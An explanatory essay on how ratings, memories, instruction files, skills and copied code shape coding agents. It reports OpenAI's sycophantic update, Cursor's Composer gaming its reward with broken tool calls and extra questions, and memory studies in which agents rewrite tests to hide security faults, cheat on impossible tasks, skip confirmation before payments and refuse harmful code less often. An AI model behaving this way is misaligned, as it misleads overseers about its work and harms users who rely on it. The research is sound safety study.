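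Changes that look harmless separately can do this together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points above the candid one. If thumbs make up 20 percent of the total reward, the candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 points. Now suppose another change halves the primary signal's gap to 0.1 points. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer would still score 0.1 points higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Removing either change would have prevented this, so neither is the sole cause.

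OpenAI's evidence about causes is similarly limited. Returning to the previous version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. But the company called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. It published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. It had seen cases where memory (stored information about a user) made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

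The instructions given to the model may have contributed too. Georgetown Law cites an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), which it says mitigated much of the harm before the full rollback. Georgetown Law puts more of the blame on user ratings, and describes a system that learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. That reading is plausible but more definite than OpenAI's evidence supports. Georgetown Law also points out that OpenAI has not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

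In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never before used thumbs data in this way, though it had been collecting the data for years. If he is right, ChatGPT users' ratings had long had little direct effect on the model's weights.

The release process had a weakness that other release processes may share. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs data, then used thumbs data again, among other measures, to judge whether users liked it. If ratings favour agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and testing, so the second use is a poor check on the first. The small-scale test went well, as did the automated evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users,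 and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' reactions had helped the update through, but they also helped to get it withdrawn. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and began the rollback on Monday. One likely reason for the change in users' reactions is that flattery is pleasant in a single answer but becomes obvious over many, especially once people compare answers in public. Users might not have reacted at all to a less obvious habit. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will block a launch over behavioural problems even when user metrics look good.

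### What people approve of in rated Claude conversations

The Claude ratings allow a more systematic look at what users reward. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, wanted to know how often conversations with an assistant could disempower the user. They mean this in a specific sense, and they looked for three kinds of potential:

- reality distortion, where the assistant might lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that neighbours are spying on him
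- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking whether her partner is a bad person
- action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending word for word whatever message the assistant writes to an ex-partner

One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Fewer than a tenth of the rated interactions showed moderate or severe potential.

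For all three kinds of potential, users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than the 79.8 percent baseline. Sharma and colleagues then looked at the smaller group of conversations that contained signs that the harm had happened. The thumbs-up rate was again above the baseline where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but substantially below it where they had acted on the assistant's guidance or adopted its moral judgments in ways that did not reflect their own values.

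The contrast makes sense if people rate by what they know at the time. Someone who believes a false story has no reason to mark down the assistant that confirmed it. But the low ratings in the other two groups are partly due to how the researchers defined them. They often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, such as users saying that a message they sent "wasn't me". People who have just said they regret following some advice will naturally rate it badly, while a thumbs-up stays in place if the user regrets the advice a week later and never returns to the conversation.

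It is less clear whether disempowering behaviour caused the higher ratings. Because a rating covers the whole conversation, a user might approve of the practical help and be indifferent to the flattery. There is also no record of how the same person would have rated a different answer, and people who look for validation may simply rate more generously. Averages can also hide behaviour that a model shows only towards particular users. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns when they looked at subject areas separately, so a difference between subjects such as programming and relationship advice doesn't explain the result.

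Timing could explain some of the gap. The thumbs-up share and the share of flagged interactions both rose during the period, with the flagged share rising most sharply around June 2025, but the comparison uses one baseline for all fourteen months. Flagged interactions therefore come disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Based on the monthly figures, if the flagged share had doubled from June onwards, timing alone would put flagged interactions about one percentage point above the baseline. Even if all of them came from June or later, the effect would be only about three points, so timing alone could not explain a much larger gap.

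Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a subject became more popular in months when its conversations showed more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rests on about fourteen monthly points, and two quantities that both trend over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The researchers also give an example in which users dislike disempowering behaviour in every subject, but mind it less in some than in others. Those subjects would gain share as the behaviour spread, which would make it look as if users wanted the behaviour.

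### Whether preference models pass the bias on

Even if users do rate such behaviour highly, a preference model used in training may not reward it. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and another model judged whether each response supported disempowerment.

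The test resembles a user choosing among parallel runs, except that a preference model makes the choice. When the model selected the highest-scoring response from increasingly large sets, up to 32 responses, the share of disempowering responses changed little. For comparison, the researchers simulated one chooser that always avoided such responses and another that always selected them.

As in the previous section, a trait shifts by eₙ times its correlation with the chooser's score, and eₙ is about 2.07 for 32 candidates. Even a correlation of 0.2 would have moved the trait by about 0.4 standard deviations. The flat result suggests that the preference model's scores had almost no correlation with the trait on these prompts. However, the judge was noisy and sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference, which would tend to hide a weak preference. The prompts were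 also deliberately unrepresentative.

So this preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in raw thumbs ratings. A provider that adds those ratings, as OpenAI did, would be combining a biased signal with one that may not offset that bias.

Other evidence suggests that judgments of single answers can favour sycophancy. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 experiment at Anthropic with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Preference models sometimes scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user's misconception above an accurate one. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. Neither result means that users prefer flattery in general. When users can check an answer, as with code that crashes, they will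 usually give an agreeable but wrong one a thumbs-down.

### Implicit ratings

Because so few people click thumbs up or thumbs down, providers also infer ratings from other user actions, such as accepting a suggestion, editing it, complaining about it or leaving. Microsoft says its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant continuously learn from people's interactions. ZenML reports that OpenAI infers negative feedback when a user writes something like "No, that's wrong".

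Nam and colleagues tested this approach by having a language model label the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. On a sample of messages, its labels matched human ones 75 percent of the time, and it was better at recognising complaints (85 percent) than approval (69 percent). Developers whose messages were labelled more negative on average in the first four weeks were somewhat less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

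Implicit ratings are plentiful, and users don't have to interrupt their work to give them. But each one measures something other than the quality of the agent's work, so an agent can score well on it without doing good work.

| What the user does | What it may indicate | How it can happen without good work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an edit | The edit is correct | The edit looks correct, or the user is in a hurry |
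| Leaves the code unchanged | The code works | Nobody has looked at it again, or it is too tangled to change safely |
| Makes only small corrections | The result is close to what she wanted | She can't tell what else is wrong |
| Doesn't complain | She is satisfied | The fault is hidden, or complaining earlier didn't help |
| Ends the session early | The task is finished | She has given up, or the agent wrongly reported success |
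| Comes back the next day | The agent is useful | Her employer requires it, or she has come to depend on it |

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand and pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. They still suggest using strongly positive and negative conversations to choose training data.

In the conversations covered by *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, which is a reason to be careful with positive feedback. For example, a user might respond warmly after getting a model to break its own rules. The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback to improve a model. That seems sensible, since a complaint usually identifies something that went wrong, while approval can have many sources.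 But this approach can't help with faults that nobody complains about.

### Training on live user responses

Cursor, the code editor with built-in agents, trains on implicit ratings almost continuously. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a developer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

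0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. A model that maximises this reward will keep quiet whenever it expects less than that. The actual reward is more complicated, but the result fits the idea. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity hardly changed. The training mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected, which is a real benefit to someone trying to concentrate, although it doesn't show that the accepted suggestions got better.

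In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no serious regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so a developer using Composer in the afternoon may be using weights updated from that morning's responses.

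In a comparison between versions, the newer version's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and its users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are small and measure the same kind of user response that is used in training. They show that users' responses can change a model's behaviour as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the code is better in ways users don't notice.

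Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. Cursor had originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. If success earned 1 and failure earned −1, a valid attempt at a task with a 30 percent chance of success would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example would earn 0. Tab's designers had deliberately used the same arithmetic to make no suggestion score better than a bad one. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures.

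Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This looked more like good behaviour than its other trick did, because questions are often welcome when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the model always benefited from asking more, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

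Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a bigger risk with live users than in simulations but are also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish real work are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, raising it must lead to a better model. The two tricks they describe support the claim that tricks are harder to get away with, because both made the agent visibly less useful. Both also exploited how Cursor converted user behaviour into rewards, rather than any mistake by the users. But if an agent silently weakens a test and the user never notices, the edit stays in the code and she doesn't complain, so the reward goes up and no statistic looks odd.

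The timing of feedback also matters. At the time of the post, most interactions were short, and Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A fault that took a week to surface would come too late to affect the reward for that edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will also cover more of what users care about, such as whether the whole feature works. However, a user has much more to check after several hours of work than after a single edit, and if she accepts more bad runs as a result, the training will reward more of them.

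## Keeping instructions, memories and code from successful runs

A provider can use users' ratings to train new model weights. Users can't change the weights themselves, but they can keep text that can carry behaviour from one run to the next. The main forms are instructions, memories that the agent saves about earlier sessions, and accepted code, which later runs read as part of the project.

| Carrier | Contents | When a later run reads it | How closely agents follow it |
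|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Commands, style rules, working practices | At the start of every session | Very closely if the rule is short and explicit, less so if the file is long |
| Skill | A procedure, sometimes with scripts and templates | When the agent thinks it is relevant, or the user calls it | Closely in many cases, once the agent opens it |
| Memory | A record of an earlier session, or a note about it | When the memory system loads it, often because the new task looks similar | Closely on similar tasks, and sometimes on tasks where it doesn't apply |
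| Accepted code | The code itself, usually without the reasons for it | When the agent looks through the project | Almost always if all the nearby files agree, rarely if only distant files do |

### Instruction files and skills

Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and many other coding agents read a similar file called AGENTS.md. Anthropic recommends using CLAUDE.md for commands, style rules and working practices that the agent can't infer from the code. The agent can write a first draft, which the user refines over time. Because Claude Code loads the whole file every session, Anthropic suggests using skills instead for procedures that matter only occasionally.

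A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task seems to need it. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a skill for checking changes to a web page. The agent opens the page in a browser, tries the new button, looks for error messages, and starts the checks again if anything fails. The same guide advises users who get a poor result to improve the setup as well, so that all future runs benefit.

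Agents follow specific instructions closely. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. The gap may be partly because projects that mention uv are also the ones that need it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect more cleanly by changing only whether the instruction file had a rule to format a new feature's output differently from the rest of the project. Agents used the different format in 117 of 120 runs with the rule and in none of 120 runs without it.

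Anthropic warns that agents start to ignore rules when an instruction file is too long, and recommends hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) for anything that must happen every time. But a short, explicit rule, whether useful or useless, is copied almost faithfully enough for small differences to add up over many rounds.

### How useless settings survive

Suppose an agent passes a certain kind of task 60 percent of the time. A user thinks of 20 tweaks to her instruction file, none of which has any effect on the pass rate. She tries each tweak three times and keeps the ones that pass every trial. The chance that a given tweak passes all three is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, so on average she will keep

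20 × 0.6³ ≈ 4.3

useless tweaks, each with a perfect record. The chance that she keeps at least one is over 99 percent.

Some of her ideas may be good, so suppose she also tries five tweaks that each raise the pass rate to 80 percent.

| Trials per tweak | Useless tweaks kept (of 20) | Helpful tweaks kept (of 5) | Share of kept tweaks that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 63% |
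| 6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 18% |

More trials remove the useless tweaks, but requiring a perfect record also removes most of the helpful ones. She would do better to compare pass rates with and without each tweak on many different tasks. Few people have time for that, and keeping tweaks with perfect records becomes more misleading as agents improve. If the agent already passes 90 percent of the time, on average between 14 and 15 of the 20 useless tweaks will pass all three trials.

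A tweak that doesn't change the pass rate can still change what the agent does. For example, an instruction to avoid rerunning slow tests might not affect whether a task passes that day, but every later run would inherit it. Such tweaks are kept by pure chance, and different users will keep different ones, so by themselves they don't move agents in a common direction. But a long instruction file with a good track record may contain many lines that have never helped.

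The remedy is to prune what has been kept. Anthropic suggests asking whether removing each line would cause mistakes, and checking whether the agent's behaviour shifts after a change. One developer who tried many of Claude Code's automation features in 2025 dropped most of them, including saved commands for fixing bugs, writing commit messages and adding tests. Some worked no better than describing the task, and the developer forgot to use others. The developer now automates only tasks they have already done a few times, then has the agent do the same task three times to see whether the results are acceptable. Three runs can't reveal a small benefit, as the table shows. Deleting whatever has not clearly helped therefore removes a few good settings, but it also limits the build-up of useless ones.

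### Controlled tests of instructions

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from popular projects without such files and 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four combinations of model and agent software attempted the tasks without a file, with a file the agent had generated and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' file. Hidden tests determined success.

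Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, and developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Each of these differences could easily be chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20 to 23 percent, because agents ran more tests and read more files. The project overviews in many files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

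*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, which gave Claude Code and Codex up to 17 tasks from three projects and ran each task three times per condition. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of runs without the project's instruction file and 55.6 percent with it, while Codex fell from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had mostly lacked programming skill, which an instruction file can't supply.

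Khatri also calculated that an experiment of this size would detect an improvement of 30 percentage points only 57 percent of the time, and that detecting a 10-point improvement reliably would require 120 to 200 tasks. A developer who tries a new instruction on one or two tasks therefore learns almost nothing about whether it helps, unless the effect is very large.

Instruction files may still be useful despite these null results. Hidden tests measure whether code works, but a team may want its file mainly to make code follow the team's conventions. Files can also save effort. In one of Khatri's projects, the file had a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, though this comparison rests on very few tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting files to requirements that agents wouldn't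 find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

Skills have done better in tests. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) evaluated 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Skills written or chosen by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models' training already covers most standard procedures. Short, focused skills helped far more than comprehensive documentation, which added less than one point.

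The average gain probably overstates what users get from a typical skill. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark leaves out many cases where a skill is useless. People had also matched the skills to the tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that in everyday use an agent chooses from whatever skills are installed and often carries memories from earlier work, and it describes a new benchmark for testing agents under those conditions. The difference matters for selection because a user typically keeps a skill after seeing it work on the task that inspired it, and the agent then has to decide when else to use it.

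On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. The biggest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance. But Li and colleagues read the runs and found recurring causes, such as a skill that prescribed an elaborate method when the agent's usual approach would have worked.

Agents that wrote their own skills scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills on the three combinations tested. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and others followed confidently worded but wrong advice. However, these agents wrote their skills before attempting the task. When a user asks an agent to write down what worked after a successful run, the result is closer to a memory than to these skills.

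### Memories and experience-following

A memory system saves information from past sessions, retrieves whatever seems related to a new request, and adds it to the agent's context. It can save a full record of what the agent did or a shorter note with a rule or lesson inferred from that record. Either way, one run can influence the next without anyone editing a file.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This is useful if the stored output was good, but if it was bad, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the system stores the new run too, later runs then have two bad examples to follow.

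The choice of which runs enter the memory therefore matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding runs, using agents that answered questions about health records, planned routes for a self-driving car, and classified attacks on computer networks. For the strictest rule, they compared each result with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human's judgment. The table gives success rates in percent.

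| Rule for adding runs to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

This is good evidence that selective retention can improve an agent. With strict selection, the health-records agent more than doubled its success rate without any change to its weights. Keeping every run was worse than adding none in two cases and made little difference in the third.

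Deleting bad memories can help an agent, but a poor judge can undo the benefit. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting memories that had led to bad results when agents reused them. With the strict judge, deletion raised success by a further 1 to 4 points. With the language model as judge, it helped the health-records agent slightly but lowered the driving agent's success by 3 points and the network agent's by almost 8, because the model sometimes misjudged results and useful memories were deleted. Users are probably close to the strict judge when they can check a result directly, but may be worse than the language model when they rely on the agent's own summary.

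The form of an agent's memory also affects how often it succeeds. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, success was 40.6 percent for a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks, 53.5 percent for one that could see records of earlier runs, and 49.0 percent for one that could see rules inferred from those runs. The agent with records did better than the agent without memory in all nine combinations. Adding the rules to the records usually lowered success, and the average with both was 49.3 percent.

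Wang and colleagues suggest that rules can do lasting damage through what they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent wrongly infers that it should always pick the first item in a shop's search results, and follows this rule in its next ten runs. Even if a user then deletes the rule, the ten runs remain in memory, and the agent may infer the same rule from them again. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it.

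Their own system stores records, generates advice for each new task when needed, and then discards the advice. It succeeded in 59.9 percent of cases on average, more than the other memory designs. Some of this gain may come from another feature, which learns what kind of advice to generate, so it isn't clear how much discarding the advice contributes.

### What agents learn from high ratings and past success

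An agent's memory can preserve behaviour that users approved by mistake. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent remembered its past actions and their ratings. The agent behaved safely for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating from the customer, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its behaviour on test requests had abruptly become much less safe.

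All three conditions for cumulative selection are present here, without any training. This is one simulated history with ten test requests at each checkpoint, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but it does show that one rating can be enough. When providers train on ratings, by contrast, a single rating usually has little effect because it is one of thousands.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which an action had repeatedly earned good feedback, each followed by a new request where the same action would harm the user or the business. In one medical example, the agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Several leading models chose the harmful action in more than 60 percent of cases with the histories, and in none without them. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates measure how easily past success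 can mislead an agent but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Keeping memories can have side effects on behaviour that nobody rated. In another experiment, a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these memories in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Any extra text about solving programming problems might have weakened the refusals, regardless of the strategies it contained.

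Shao and colleagues reduced both problems, but did not eliminate them, by telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent, and the average rate of harmful choices in the feedback experiment fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

Memories of what a user believes can have a similar effect on factual answers. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, asked models factual questions with and without a memory of the user expressing a common misconception. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent when the memory was included. Users who prefer an assistant that remembers their views may therefore get more answers that repeat their mistakes.

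### The Memory Trap

In the refund example, the original rating was a mistake. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories can also cause harm when everything in the original session was reasonable. An agent first completed a harmless scripted session. It then faced a different task in a new session, with either no memory, a transcript of the first session, or its own note about that session. The right behaviour on the second task was the same in every case, so any increase in harmful behaviour was due to the memory. The experiments covered five Claude models and GPT-5.6, though not every model was in every experiment.

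In the first stage of an experiment on repairing software tests, the agent found a correct program that it couldn't edit and a test written for the program's old behaviour. The right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agent's notes often contained a rule to update the test whenever it didn't match the program.

In Liang and colleagues' second stage, by contrast, the test was right to fail because the program was a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the fault. In 82 percent of its runs with notes on 50 such cases, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3 percent of runs without memory. On the 27 cases that involved security, three of the models hid the fault in 77 to 80 percent of runs with notes, and in at most 15 percent without memory. For Sonnet 4.6 and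 Sonnet 5, a note from a single harmless session raised the overall rate above 50 percent.

Most of the time, the agents repeated the edit that had been right before, changing the test's expected result to match what the program did. In one case, a faulty permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, and in 30 of those the new test required that an unknown user be able to delete things. Anyone who later fixed the permission check would see the test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

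Liang and colleagues then used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written requirements, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes from the harmless repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 percent. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, went only from 18 to 19 percent, so the problem doesn't simply grow with ability.

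The tests could be passed only by cheating, so a user who looked only at whether they passed would see Opus 4.8's apparent success rate rise from 29 to 74 percent once it had the note, and would have good reason to keep it. Liang and colleagues didn't study this choice, and most real tasks can be passed honestly, but when a task can't be, users who select notes by their results would probably favour the harmful one.

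In a second experiment, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation while it did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent later faced high-stakes tasks, such as making a large payment, where it needed to ask the user or run a check first. With notes from the chores, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking or checking first in 66 to 81 percent of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35 to 58 percent. Without memory, both did so in less than 1 percent. The agents also skipped checks that they could have run without bothering the user.

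Errors in the notes were part of the problem. A judge rated 93 percent of the notes as broader than what the user had said. For example, permission to delete one file had become a standing rule against asking for confirmation. But transcripts of the same sessions, which were accurate, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10 and 60 percent for these two models. In the test-repair experiment, transcripts were much safer than notes and made a clear difference only for Sonnet 4.6.

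Users would struggle to catch such notes by reading them, because notes that looked broader did not consistently cause more harm. The experiments are also limited evidence about everyday use, because nearly all the models came from one company, the researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to reveal failures, and the agents always loaded the relevant memory. A real system might never retrieve a note about old files when the user asks for a payment.

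### Accepted code as precedent

Code from one run can influence later runs without a memory system, because an agent that adds a feature usually reads the surrounding code first. *Getting started with loops* advises users to keep a project clean because Claude follows the patterns already in it. Developers commit more than half of the lines their agents write, so agents increasingly follow examples that earlier agents wrote.

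Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in 5,625 trials with four combinations of model and agent software. They chose six decisions that don't affect whether a program works, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. When the researchers rewrote the existing files to do the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials.

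Results varied more when the existing files followed different patterns. The project had three files that handled the same kind of data as the new feature. Agents copied a given pattern in 21 percent of trials when one of the three files used it, 49 percent when two did, and 96 percent when all three did. In both mixed cases, agents copied the pattern less often than its share of the files would suggest. If the new feature added a fourth file, a pattern used in one of the original three would on average make up (1 + 0.21)/4, or about 30 percent, of the files, down from 33 percent.

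The agents' own preferences explain at least some of this. Five of the six patterns went against the agents' defaults. The agents copied the one pattern that matched their default in 45 percent of trials when only one file in three used it. An odd choice that a user accepts once may therefore become less common as agents add more files, while one that matches the model's defaults can spread. The riskiest time may be the start of a project, when the first accepted file is the only example, although Zhu and colleagues did not test projects that small.

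Where a pattern appears can matter more than how many examples of it there are. When three files contained the pattern, agents adopted it in 96 percent of trials if the files dealt with the same kind of data, but in only 4 percent if they dealt with a different kind. In one setting, agents adopted the pattern in 11 of 15 trials when there was a single example in the file that listed tasks, and in none when there were two examples in other files. A pattern may therefore spread quickly within one part of a project without reaching the rest.

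The agents in these experiments had instructions to follow the project's conventions, which probably strengthened the effect. Most teams also want agents to copy existing patterns, since consistent code is easier to maintain. Every option worked, so the trials don't show that agents would copy a pattern they could recognise as a fault.

Shao and colleagues studied faults in small tools that agents write for themselves and then reuse. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5 percent of the time. Depending on the model, a flaw in the saved tool accounted for between 24 and 48 percent of all cases. The tool had worked well on the first task, so a user who judged it by that task would have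 kept it.

People can override a precedent with explicit guidance. Zhu and colleagues compared different kinds of guidance in projects where every existing file went against the choice they wanted. Without guidance, agents never made that choice in 60 trials. They made it in 38 of 60 trials with a code example, and in 59 of 60 with a written rule that was explicitly given priority over existing code. Examples probably do worse because the agent has to weigh them against all the other examples in the project, whereas with the rule it knows which to follow. But somebody has to notice the inherited pattern before writing a rule against it, and noticing is easy for a naming style but much harder for a test that passes when it should fail.

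## Sharing prompts, skills and personas with other users

A setting that a user keeps for herself survives as long as she thinks it works. If she posts it online, other people also have to notice it, try it, keep it and pass it on. The average number of new posts that each post leads to is

R = (people who see it) × (share who try it) × (share of those who keep it) × (share of those who post it)

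Only the third factor depends directly on how well the setting works. The table compares two invented skills.

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| People who see each post | 50 | 100 |
| Share of them who try it | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those who keep it | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those who post it | 10% | 20% |
| New posts per post (R) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Skill A satisfies twice as large a share of the people who try it as Skill B does, but A dies out. If each skill started with 100 posts, the tenth round of copying would produce about 11 posts of A and 11,000 of B.

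Sharing also distorts the evidence that users see. In the earlier example, a useless tweak to an instruction file had a 21.6 percent chance of passing three trials in a row. If 1,000 people try it, about 216 will see it pass all three trials and may post about it. The other 784 have less reason to post, so a newcomer may read many sincere reports of success and few of failure.

### One skill's path through GitHub

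Skills are easier to trace than prompts because developers often store them in public repositories with dated histories. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used these histories to reconstruct which GitHub repositories had copied skills from which others. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies.

To publish such a skill, a developer only has to add a folder to a public repository. Others can then copy it into their own repositories, though Seddik found that they copy whole catalogs or large bundles far more often than a single skill. Some of the 972 may therefore have web-design-guidelines only because it came with another skill that someone wanted.

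The reconstructed path shows roughly how skills travel, but not who wrote them. Seddik checked the method on 1,534 folders where an installation tool had recorded the true source. The dates were nearly always right to within a week, but the method identified the right source in only 26.7 percent of cases, because it tends to name large catalogs instead.

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared skills on the public registry skills.sh with copies in ordinary software projects. Developers had taken 1,841 of the 2,462 copies almost word for word, and they left 53 percent of the copies unchanged afterwards. Those who edited a skill on arrival often just reformatted it or fitted it to their project. For example, one developer changed a skill for Android apps to use the software library the project already used.

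When developers edit their copies, they rarely change some of the instructions about the agent's conduct. Among the edited copies that Gao and colleagues analysed, 5.9 percent had changes to how the agent handles failures, and 1.6 percent had changes to how it interacts with the user. Developers do read some of the rules, since they changed a constraint or recommendation, such as how to name branches, in 31 percent of the edited copies. But a poor instruction about when to ask the user, or what to do when a test fails, would probably remain after many rounds of copying.

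Corrections spread much less widely than the original text. Only 20.9 percent of the copies in Seddik's data incorporated a later edit of their source. Gao and colleagues found that 40 percent of the copies that developers had never changed were out of date because the original had since changed. If an author fixes a skill that makes agents skip a check, most existing copies will keep the fault.

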